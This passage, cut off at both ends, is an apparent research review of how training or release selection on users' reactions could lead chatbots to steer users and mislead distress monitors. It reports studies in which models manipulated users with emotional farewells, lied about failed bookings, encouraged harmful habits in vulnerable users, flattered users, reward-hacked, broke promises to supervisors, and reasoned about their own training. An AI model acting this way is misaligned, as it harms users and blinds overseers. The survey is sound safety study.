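| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 16.1 | 43.5% | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 13.8 | 39.1% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
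| Protests that it is too soon | 0.98 | 10.5 | 55.3% | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| Begs, saying it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 9.9 | 54.2% | 2.1% | 20.8% |

All five tactics produced more messages than the friendly goodbye. Participants' ratings suggest that hinting at something unsaid worked by making people curious, and that anger helped explain the extra messages for every tactic. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. About three-quarters of the people who kept writing said again that they wanted to leave, so a company would have been wrong to take the extra messages as a sign of satisfaction.

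The wording of the messages could also mislead a monitor. When the companion begged users to stay, more than half of those who wrote back did so politely, and some tried to comfort it. One wrote, "You have been more than enough." A classifier for user satisfaction would probably count that as praise, although the user was trying to leave. Politeness also makes complaints a poor measure of the problem, because even when the companion pretended to grab users, only about a third of those who wrote back objected.

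This experiment is strong evidence about how the companion's reply affects the number of messages users send, because the researchers assigned the reply at random and counted the messages that followed. It is weaker evidence about ordinary departures, because the participants were paid and the instructions told them when to say goodbye. The experiment also didn't test the case that matters most for a distress monitor, in which the chatbot says goodbye first and the user has more to say. The friendly goodbye drew about one further message for every four participants, but they had already said that they were leaving.

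### Beliefs, wants and later messages

A change in tone may last only for one conversation, but a change in belief could affect what someone writes for months. In experiments by Smith and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot changed what people believed. A monitor reads only what users write, so a change in belief would have to last until the user next wrote about the subject, and then affect what they chose to mention. Changing someone's view of a tax would have no effect on a distress monitor, but convincing the woman who lost her job that sleepless nights were nothing unusual might stop her from mentioning them.

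An effect that is clear in a survey may not appear in users' messages. In Derner and colleagues' map task, people who used the friendly chatbot rated the conversation about 6 points higher on a scale from 19 to 133 and found the embassy more often (76% against 62%). But their messages contained no clear increase in positive words, so a satisfaction monitor that counted such words would have missed the improvement.

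Users may similarly keep their dissatisfaction out of the chat. In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, emotional farewells made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others. The begging and coercive messages had the strongest effects. The company would eventually learn of some of this dissatisfaction through cancelled subscriptions and bad reviews. But the polite replies in the earlier experiment suggest that many users would not tell the chatbot, so a monitor that reads only their messages would miss it.

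In other cases, what people thought and what they wrote changed together. Participants who talked to one of Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbots saw less risk to their privacy than those who talked to a direct one, and were less likely to report giving false details. This suggests that how honestly users answer depends partly on what they think of the chatbot. The chatbots differed in several ways at once, so the experiment does not prove that trust caused the honesty. If trust does make users more honest, a chatbot that lost their trust would also make their messages less reliable as evidence of how they are doing.

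De Freitas and colleagues' companion also changed what users wanted, though the effect was small and passing. A single hint made people curious about what the companion had left unsaid, and every reply the researchers read showed that curiosity. It appeared in users' own words within seconds. The kind of preference shift that would be a problem for monitoring is slower and leaves less visible evidence.

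There is much less evidence about slow changes. Heffner and colleagues collected happiness ratings over only minutes, and Wei and colleagues did not test their theory of drifting preferences on people. None of the experiments described here checked whether users who had come to expect less from a chatbot also complained less to it.

The size of such an effect is therefore unknown, and the effect would be hard to notice in messages. When a chatbot begs someone to stay, the result is extra text that researchers can read and count. If the woman stopped asking about her debts because she no longer expected help with them, the only sign would be the absence of those questions. A monitor could score each of her messages correctly and still not flag her.

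## What would give a model a reason to steer users?

The woman who lost her job could stop mentioning her debts even if nothing in the model's training had rewarded her silence. A developer who wants to reduce steering has to know what produces it, and there are three possibilities:

- Incidental steering is a side effect of style, such as a habit of cheerful goodbyes picked up from human writing.
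- Selected steering has become more common because it scored well. Replies that drew calmer messages earned more reward, or the version that wrote them won a comparison. The model needs no notion of a monitor.
- Goal-directed steering occurs when the model represents the signal, or the system that reads it, and chooses replies because it expects them to move the signal.

All three can produce the same "thanks", so transcripts alone will rarely tell them apart. Experiments could:

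| Kind of steering | Experiment | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | Repeat the training without the user-based signal | The steering is just as strong |
| Selected | Repeat the training with more or less weight on the signal | The steering grows and shrinks with the weight |
| Goal-directed | Change only what the model believes the monitor favours | The replies follow the new belief |

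One kind of steering can also develop into another. Training can reward an incidental habit, and rewarding enough such habits might produce a model that tries to influence the signal. Goal-directed steering would then also pass the test for selected steering, so the experiment on beliefs is needed to tell the two apart.

### From a reply to a reward

A reply can change how the user feels, what she writes, or both. The monitor reads her message, and the company may use the monitor's output to train the model or decide which version to release.

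A model has an incentive to steer users if the company counts a monitor's reading of their messages towards the model's reward. A reply that leads users to hide distress then gets a higher reward than one that leads them to reveal it. If the reading only triggers a banner, hiding distress doesn't increase the reward.

In a causal influence diagram, arrows run from an agent's decision, through the things it affects, to the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if it could score better by influencing it. In a diagram with a single decision, the agent can have this incentive only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the score. For a chatbot, the chain runs from the reply through the user's message and the monitor's reading to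 the reward. Removing the arrow from the reading to the reward breaks that chain, but another may remain, for instance if the user's thumbs-up also counts towards the reward.

The diagram shows where an incentive could exist, but not how strong it is or whether the resulting influence would be good. The reading improves whether a reply solves the woman's problem or silences her, so a developer who removes the arrow also removes the reward for real help, unless another measure provides it.

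In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) applied such diagrams to news recommenders. They define "user tampering" as a recommender changing people's opinions as part of a strategy to increase their long-term engagement. In their simulation, a simple learning algorithm used its early recommendations to polarise users, then did better by recommending political content that suited their new views. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that the algorithm could find this strategy but leaves open whether real readers would respond the same way.

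### Links that nobody calls training

User-based signals can shape a model's behaviour even if the company never uses them as a reward. The company might run an A/B test and release the version that gets fewer complaints. Engineers might rewrite the chatbot's standing instructions until the metrics on a dashboard improve, or keep only conversations that ended happily for the next round of training. An instruction such as "make sure the user leaves satisfied" makes satisfaction an explicit goal for the model. Even if the company ignores all its signals, customers who prefer a soothing chatbot may switch to one, and their choices affect which products survive.

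Selection can have a large effect even when every step looks harmless. Suppose a company builds ten equally helpful candidates for each release. Their flag rates vary around the current rate, with a standard deviation of 5% of that rate, only because some candidates lead users to write more openly than others. If the company always releases the candidate with the fewest flags, each release lowers the rate by about 7.7% on average. After six releases, each built on the last winner, the rate is down by about 38%, even though users are no better off and nobody has trained a model to reduce flags.

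This would be selected steering. An auditor who examined only the training rewards would find nothing wrong, so they would also need to know how the company chose between versions.

### When steering pays off later

A model's incentive to steer users also depends on how many future messages count toward its reward. Suppose the model earns 0 to 10 points for each user message, depending on how calm the message sounds. When a woman writes that she lost her job, the model could ask what happened, and she would describe it in two unhappy messages. It could instead tell her that dwelling on bad news only makes things worse. That would hurt her at first, but she would then keep her troubles to herself, and her later messages would score higher.

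| Model's reply | Her next message | The message after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what happened | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Tells her not to dwell on it | 3 | 9 | 12 |

If the reward counts only the next message, the question scores 5 points and the rebuke 3. The rebuke scores higher over the whole conversation, with 12 points to the question's 10. Developers often choose something in between, multiplying later rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The rebuke then scores higher if 3 + 9γ is greater than 5 + 5γ, which means γ must be above one half.

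Rewarding a model based only on the user's next message still leaves some incentive to steer. A cheerful goodbye gets an immediate "thanks", so this reward would encourage it. The same reward would also discourage good care that takes time to work, such as a question that brings out a painful answer before the user starts to feel better.

The way points add up also affects whether the model has a reason to prolong or end a conversation. If every message can only earn points, a longer conversation earns more, so the model has a reason to keep the user talking. If each distressed message subtracts a point, the model can prevent further losses by ending the conversation. A company using either scheme could say that it rewards its chatbot for calmer users.

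### How a training method can reveal an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* shows how a developer can choose a short-sighted reward and still get a model that acts as if later rewards counted. The paper draws three distinctions about a system's incentive to change its own inputs, as a chatbot does when it steers users. The incentive is present if changing the inputs would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up this behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the learner does behave this way.

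The researchers built simple environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal an incentive. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its past self. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's reward but takes a full point from the next round's. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 points per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

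The agent is supposed to care only about the current round, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperating corresponds to steering users, because the agent gives up something now to improve the conditions under which it will score later. Agents with ordinary training passed the test.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth. The reward was the same and each agent still trained on the current round alone, but many agents now cooperated. An agent that had cooperated in the previous round started from a better position, so it tended to score well and get copied. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

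A second unit test gave similar results. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one made the other less variable afterwards, and easier to predict. Learners trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this, but those trained with population-based training often did.

Training can also reveal a hidden incentive without comparing learners. In the repeated game, a common algorithm called Q-learning kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to value only the current reward. The algorithm learns the average reward that follows each action. An agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation appears to go with high rewards. When the researchers moved agents between copies of the game, so that each agent's cooperation benefited a different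 agent, cooperation fell to near its usual low level.

They also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topic it showed them and drifted away if they disliked it. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak learners could not exploit the incentive. Moving learners between environments did not help in this simulation. The users' reactions were built into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify such changes, but not how easily real people change.

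Like population-based training, a company's release process compares versions, keeps the winner and builds on it. If the company chose the version with the fewest monthly complaints, it would favour those that had most lowered users' expectations over several weeks. This could happen even if the company had trained each version only on experts' ratings of single replies and believed that no version could gain from lowering expectations.

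### Rewards that the model can change

The two-turn example assumed that the woman's standards stayed the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when they change. Most theory treats a person's preferences as fixed. In the paper's model, the reward function can change over time, partly in response to what the AI does, so "doing what the user wants" becomes ambiguous.

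Suppose the woman at first rates practical help with her debts a 7 and sympathy alone a 2. After months of hearing only sympathy, she no longer expects help and rates sympathy a 9. If the developer scores each reply by what she wants at the time, the model eventually scores higher by lowering her expectations than by helping her. Scoring every reply by her original wishes removes that advantage, but then the model must also ignore any changes she makes to those wishes for good reasons. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the right objective and found that each either allowed some undesirable influence or was overly cautious about changing people at all.

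Kirk and colleagues find the same difficulty in relationships between people and chatbots. A relationship can change both what the user wants and how she perceives the chatbot's behaviour, so the target and the feedback both change. They call it social reward hacking when an AI uses social cues to earn short-term reward at the user's expense. The idea combines reward hacking, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up, with social engineering, in which a scammer builds trust to get information or money.

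Their examples of social reward hacking include flattery that results from training on users' approval and companion chatbots that talk users out of deleting the app. They also list users disclosing information as a short-term reward. That reward would encourage a chatbot to draw out more distress, so social reward hacking could raise a monitor's reading as well as lower it.

The concept covers both selected and goal-directed steering because Kirk and colleagues do not require intent. They expect people's relationships with chatbots to last longer as the chatbots remember more and adapt to each user. Longer relationships would give slow forms of steering more time to produce a benefit, if the developer's reward or release decision covers the whole period.

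### Do current models pursue their grader's approval?

Goal-directed steering requires a model that represents what its grader rates favorably and acts on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In its definition, the grader may be the system that scores replies in training, an automated test, or a monitor that watches the model after release. A chatbot would therefore be a reward-seeker if it discouraged sad messages because it expected a distress monitor to rate cheerful ones more favorably.

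Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader and developers favor the same behavior. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards one style of Python code while users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, the difference between their code measures reward-seeking.

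The documents must describe users and the grader as having opposing preferences. In early experiments, they described only one party's wishes, and the models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model could then have adopted the grader's style to please users. Stating the opposing preferences in the prompt instead would not work well, because some models recognise such a conflict as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and submitted the code that users were supposed to prefer.

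Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. Their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In one evaluation of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a test of whether the model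 would falsify regulatory reports.

Training a model to cheat on tests also increased reward-seeking. After such training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by 86 percentage points, up from 33. A version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which had not learned to cheat as thoroughly, changed much less.

These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because the tasks involved code and the o3 versions had not gone through pre-release safety training. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason explicitly about graders in programming tasks but rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary conversation, which would produce selected steering. To test for goal-directed steering, researchers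 could teach one copy of a chatbot that a distress monitor rewards calm and another copy that it rewards openness, then compare how often each asks a troubled user to say more.

The effect also doesn't appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3 during a training course and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One attempt on a different model does not refute the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always lead to reward-seeking.

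Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out rare, provided the training is diverse enough. Chatbots talk with many kinds of people about many subjects, and leaving the user sounding content would score well in most of those conversations. By this reasoning, varied training on user reactions could favour that strategy.

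A model might also aim at something close to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several such motivations are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking. For example, a chatbot could come to seek users' thanks without caring how the grader judges them. Changing its beliefs about the grader would then have little effect on its replies, so the experiment would not detect the steering.

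A few models already reason about the effects of their own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, that training might reinforce what it was about to do. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought matched its developers' intentions. A chatbot with the same ability could in principle consider how a user's thanks would affect its later training. This would go beyond trying to please the monitor in the current conversation.

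### Why the incentive may be weak

Distress is too rare to be an efficient training signal. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts or plans, so a training run that sampled 10,000 ordinary messages would include about five of them. The monitor's readings are also inaccurate, so a reply that led a user to hide distress would sometimes earn no reward because the monitor would have missed the distress anyway. A harmless reply would sometimes lose points because of a false alarm.

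It is also hard to tell which reply earned the reward. If the model receives one score at the end of a conversation with 40 replies, simple training methods credit all 40 equally, even if only one of them led to the user's silence. These errors average out over enough conversations, but when the signal is rare, few conversations are useful. A change in expectations that takes months is even harder to trace to particular replies, and a reward that covers only one conversation would not reflect it.

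Many distress monitors may also play no part in training. OpenAI and Anthropic say theirs trigger banners, alerts and switches to a different model. If the monitors' readings are used only for these purposes, they give the chatbot no reason to steer users, however inaccurate they are.

These are strong reasons to doubt that current chatbots have learned to evade distress monitors in particular. They apply less to release decisions, which can draw on far more data than a training run. Distinguishing a flag rate of 0.05% from 0.04% takes about 700,000 messages from each version of the chatbot, by the usual statistical standards. An A/B test on 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would collect that many within a week.

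They also apply less to signs of satisfaction, which are much more common. Nam and colleagues found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of the turns they analysed. Some developers, including Han and colleagues at Meta, have trained models on users' reactions. Rewarding thanks could make cheerful deflection more common. The distress monitor would then flag fewer distressed users, even though its readings were never part of any reward.

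## Has training on users' reactions already produced such behaviour?

Training on users' reactions has already led versions of Meta's chatbot to say goodbye more often and ask fewer questions. Other developers have trained models on thumbs-up ratings and on programmers' responses to suggested code, and researchers have tried similar training with simulated users. None of these projects checked whether a distress monitor still detected distressed users after the training.

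### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's chatbot can give a reply a heart, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues picked hearts as a training signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Thumbs-up ratings were also linked to continued use, but more weakly.

The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Given a random reply that got a heart and one that didn't, the classifier scores the first higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would earn fewer hearts, alongside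 checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. A company that did this would be selecting models for hearts even if it never trained them on hearts.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, changing only how much the classifier's score counted. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. At each step, the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the best-scoring one. In Meta's A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

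| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions, compared with baseline | – | About half | About half |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The significance test treated every prompt as independent, although one user can give many hearts. The 28% rise passed the test easily and is much more likely to be real than the 9.7% rise, which only just passed and could be due to chance.

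The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The classifier therefore learned to score farewells highly, and the chatbot learned to produce them. The aggressive version sometimes answered gibberish with one goodbye after another. In another example, a user greeted the chatbot and the high-scoring reply was that it had been nice chatting.

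Both hearts and goodbyes increased with the weight on hearts, which is good evidence of selected steering, at least of a signal that users click. Follow-up questions fell by about half at either weight, so even a small reward for hearts changed how the chatbot ended its replies. It is less clear that the goodbyes caused the extra hearts, because the trained versions also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Han and colleagues suspect that this change of tone made users more engaged.

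The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version that earned the most hearts, so two reasonable measures of quality moved in opposite directions. The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on experts' judgements, so it doesn't measure how much help users actually got. The hearts may still have been an accurate sign of pleasure, because users may simply have enjoyed the cheerful replies.

For a distress monitor, the drop in questions may matter more than the rise in goodbyes, which appeared in only about two more replies per hundred. Zhan and colleagues' experiment showed that people tell a chatbot more about themselves when it asks, so fewer questions could mean that users disclose less distress. Meta's study did not test this inference, because Han and colleagues measured the chatbot's replies and users' heart reactions but not what users wrote next.

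There are also reasons to doubt the effect would be large. The follow-up questions included stock endings such as "How can I help you further?", which may not get users to say much. In the paper's example of an unhappy user, the ordinary reply and the high-scoring one both invite the user to talk about what is wrong, but the high-scoring reply replaces the closing question, "What's on your mind?", with a list of resources. Some users would probably talk about the problem after either reply, and the resources might help those who didn't.

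However, hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship, where people are likely to talk about their feelings. If users disclosed less in these conversations, a monitor would lose important information.

### Training on simulated users

Meta's other two rewards limited what the chatbot would do to earn a heart. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when user feedback is the only reward. Its main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, with other language models playing the users. Repeatedly training a model this way on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

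Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from replies labelled good or bad. It doesn't need two replies to the same prompt, so it suits the ratings companies get from users. In each round, the simulated users rated the model's replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations served as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. The researchers updated the model, collected new conversations with it, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

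They built four environments, each with thousands of opening situations:

| Environment | What happens | What users tend to reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling | Approval of the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Replies that don't mention the error | To say that the booking worked, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
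| Advice on actions | A user wonders whether to try something harmful | The good mood that follows from trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A user asks about a divisive subject | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had already received safety training, and at first it behaved well in almost all of these situations. It began giving harmful replies within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way.

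The model's behaviour in the booking environment comes closest to steering complaints. If the model persuades a user that it's the wrong season to visit New York, the user may drop the plan without learning that the booking failed, and so not give a low rating.

In the therapy environment, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of vulnerable users, who would reward harmful replies. Each user came with a short background, which for vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. A developer who read 50 random conversations would then have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

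In another version of the experiment, the clue was a colour preference instead of a character trait. Vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. When the two groups had identical backgrounds, the model had to tell them apart from the conversation itself and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

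A model that can recognise which users reward a harmful reply might also learn which ones will accept a quick reassurance. But 2% of users is about thirteen times the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and targeting that smaller group would probably take far more data.

#### Why the safeguards sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues tried filtering the training data by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot seemed to behave harmfully. This often helped. In the booking environment, however, the filter caught false claims that a booking had succeeded but was less good at catching replies that gently discouraged the user from booking. The chatbot stopped making the false claims and discouraged users more often. In the therapy environment, the filter was good at spotting harmful replies, yet the chatbot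 still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that got through.

They also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the model still encouraged harmful habits in the therapy environment. But its scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users or flatter them) improved, so it looked safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. Many harmful models scored about the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference.

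Some models wrote out their reasoning before replying. They nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and sometimes described deceiving the user for that purpose. Such reasoning might suggest goal-directed steering, but Williams and colleagues caution that it may not reflect how a model reached its reply.

#### What simulated users can show

These experiments show that a common kind of training can teach a model harmful ways to please users, if such ways exist and the users reward them. They don't show how many real people would reward them. The model being trained may also learn to exploit quirks of the language model that plays the user. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that always lead to better ratings.

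Conversations in the therapy environment consisted of one message and one reply, which the user rated without writing back. The experiment could show that the model encouraged a gambler, but not whether he would then have stopped mentioning his debts in messages that a distress monitor would read. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was unstable and did not make the model significantly more harmful than training over one or two. These experiments therefore did not test steering that is rewarded only later.

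Simulated audiences can sometimes predict what people will prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences liked. In simulation, one trained model's sales pitches won about 56% of comparisons with the original model's pitches. Real people comparing pitches from the trained and original versions of that model also chose the trained version's 56% of the time (520 of 925 choices). Deceptive or otherwise harmful content became more common after training in most of the comparisons, although one model's social media posts contained less disinformation.

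That is encouraging for simulation, but choosing between two product descriptions is much simpler than deciding what to tell a chatbot during a crisis. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on feedback from paid annotators led models to mislead real people about factual questions and computer code. That study makes their result more plausible, though it too concerned how people judge answers rather than what they disclose.

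### Fewer complaints about code

A developer can turn a user's next message into a reward, as well as hearts and ratings. The research system in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) does this with a list of keywords. "Thanks" and "continue" raise the reward, while "incorrect" and "redo" lower it. The reward counts for less if the next message seems to be about something else. The system uses the reward to update what it has learned about the user, but doesn't change the language model. Under such a scheme, the "thanks" from the woman who lost her job would raise the reward for the reply that sent her to bed.

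Cursor trains Composer, its commercial coding model, on programmers' reactions to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns those reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version, sometimes only five hours after the last. In an A/B test, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%.

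The fall in dissatisfied messages could have come from steering, but the second figure makes that less likely. Programmers who disliked an edit would probably remove it, whatever they wrote to the model. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which would itself have prevented some complaints. The most plausible explanation is that the product improved, although Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say whether dissatisfied messages were part of the reward.

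Cursor reports two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it lost points for a bad edit but not for making no edit. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

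Composer's questions worked because they postponed the edit, whatever the user answered, so they are not evidence that Composer manipulated what users wrote. The case is useful mainly as a contrast with Meta. Training on user reactions made Meta's chatbot ask fewer questions and Composer ask more, in both cases because of a detail of the reward that nobody had intended to matter.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people with work to do notice when a model isn't helping. This is convincing for code, since a broken program keeps failing until somebody fixes it, but less so when users can't see what went wrong, as in the simulated bookings. Someone who leaves a chat feeling briefly reassured can't know what she would have said if the chatbot had asked a better question.

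### Thumbs-up ratings and flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also encouraged users' doubts, anger and rash decisions.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this reward and several other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this effect, in which training increases sycophancy if agreeable replies are overrepresented among high-scoring replies.

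Users' reactions influenced the decision to release the update as well as its training. The people who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add that this version had beaten several other candidates. Four employees told them that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

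Accounts of the cause differ somewhat. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account treats ratings as one cause among several, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of the update with and without the new reward. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the version the company restored was also too flattering. That suggests other causes, but the restored version may also have learned from thumbs ratings, which OpenAI's first statement describes as a normal part of how it trains its models.

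The episode shows that favourable reactions can hide a problem from a large developer. It doesn't show that a distress monitor failed, because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An early warning came in March, when people who had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT emailed Altman and other leaders. If OpenAI had been monitoring for distress, the readings might well have gone up, since a model that feeds people's anger and doubts gives them reason to express more of both.

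The pressure to please users continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

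#### What users rate highly

Anthropic's research on disempowerment helps explain why ratings can mislead in this way. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They found that users rated conversations with a potential for disempowerment above the baseline, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

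The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, but those who appeared to have acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't their own gave far fewer. Sharma and colleagues explain that the signs of those two harms often included regret, whereas people who adopt a false belief usually don't know that it is false. Ratings may therefore discourage harm that users notice and reward harm that they don't. The woman who goes to bed believing her sleeplessness is nothing unusual probably wouldn't notice the harm.

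These data are observational, so they can't show that disempowering replies caused the higher ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The data include only users who chose to give a rating. They also don't show that Anthropic trained Claude on these ratings or that such training changed its behaviour.

Sharma and colleagues ran one experiment on that last step. They used a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer and whose scores developers can use as a reward. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select among them. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The share of disempowering replies among those selected changed little as the number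 of candidates grew. So the bias in users' raw ratings doesn't necessarily carry over to the reward, but this preference model didn't noticeably reduce disempowering replies either.

Signs of vulnerability became more common in the rated conversations over the year. Sharma and colleagues cannot tell whether users were worse off, had become more comfortable talking about their troubles, or were a different group. If a distress monitor's readings rose, its operator would face the same uncertainty.

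### How close the cases come to a misled monitor

The table ranks the five cases by how much of the path from a rewarded user reaction to a misled monitor each one supports, from most to least.

| Case | What changed in the replies | What users did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's hearts | More goodbyes, about half as many follow-up questions | Gave more hearts | Users' later messages and any distress monitor |
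| Williams and colleagues' simulations | Lies, encouragement of harmful habits, discouragement from booking | Gave higher ratings | Real users and any distress monitor |
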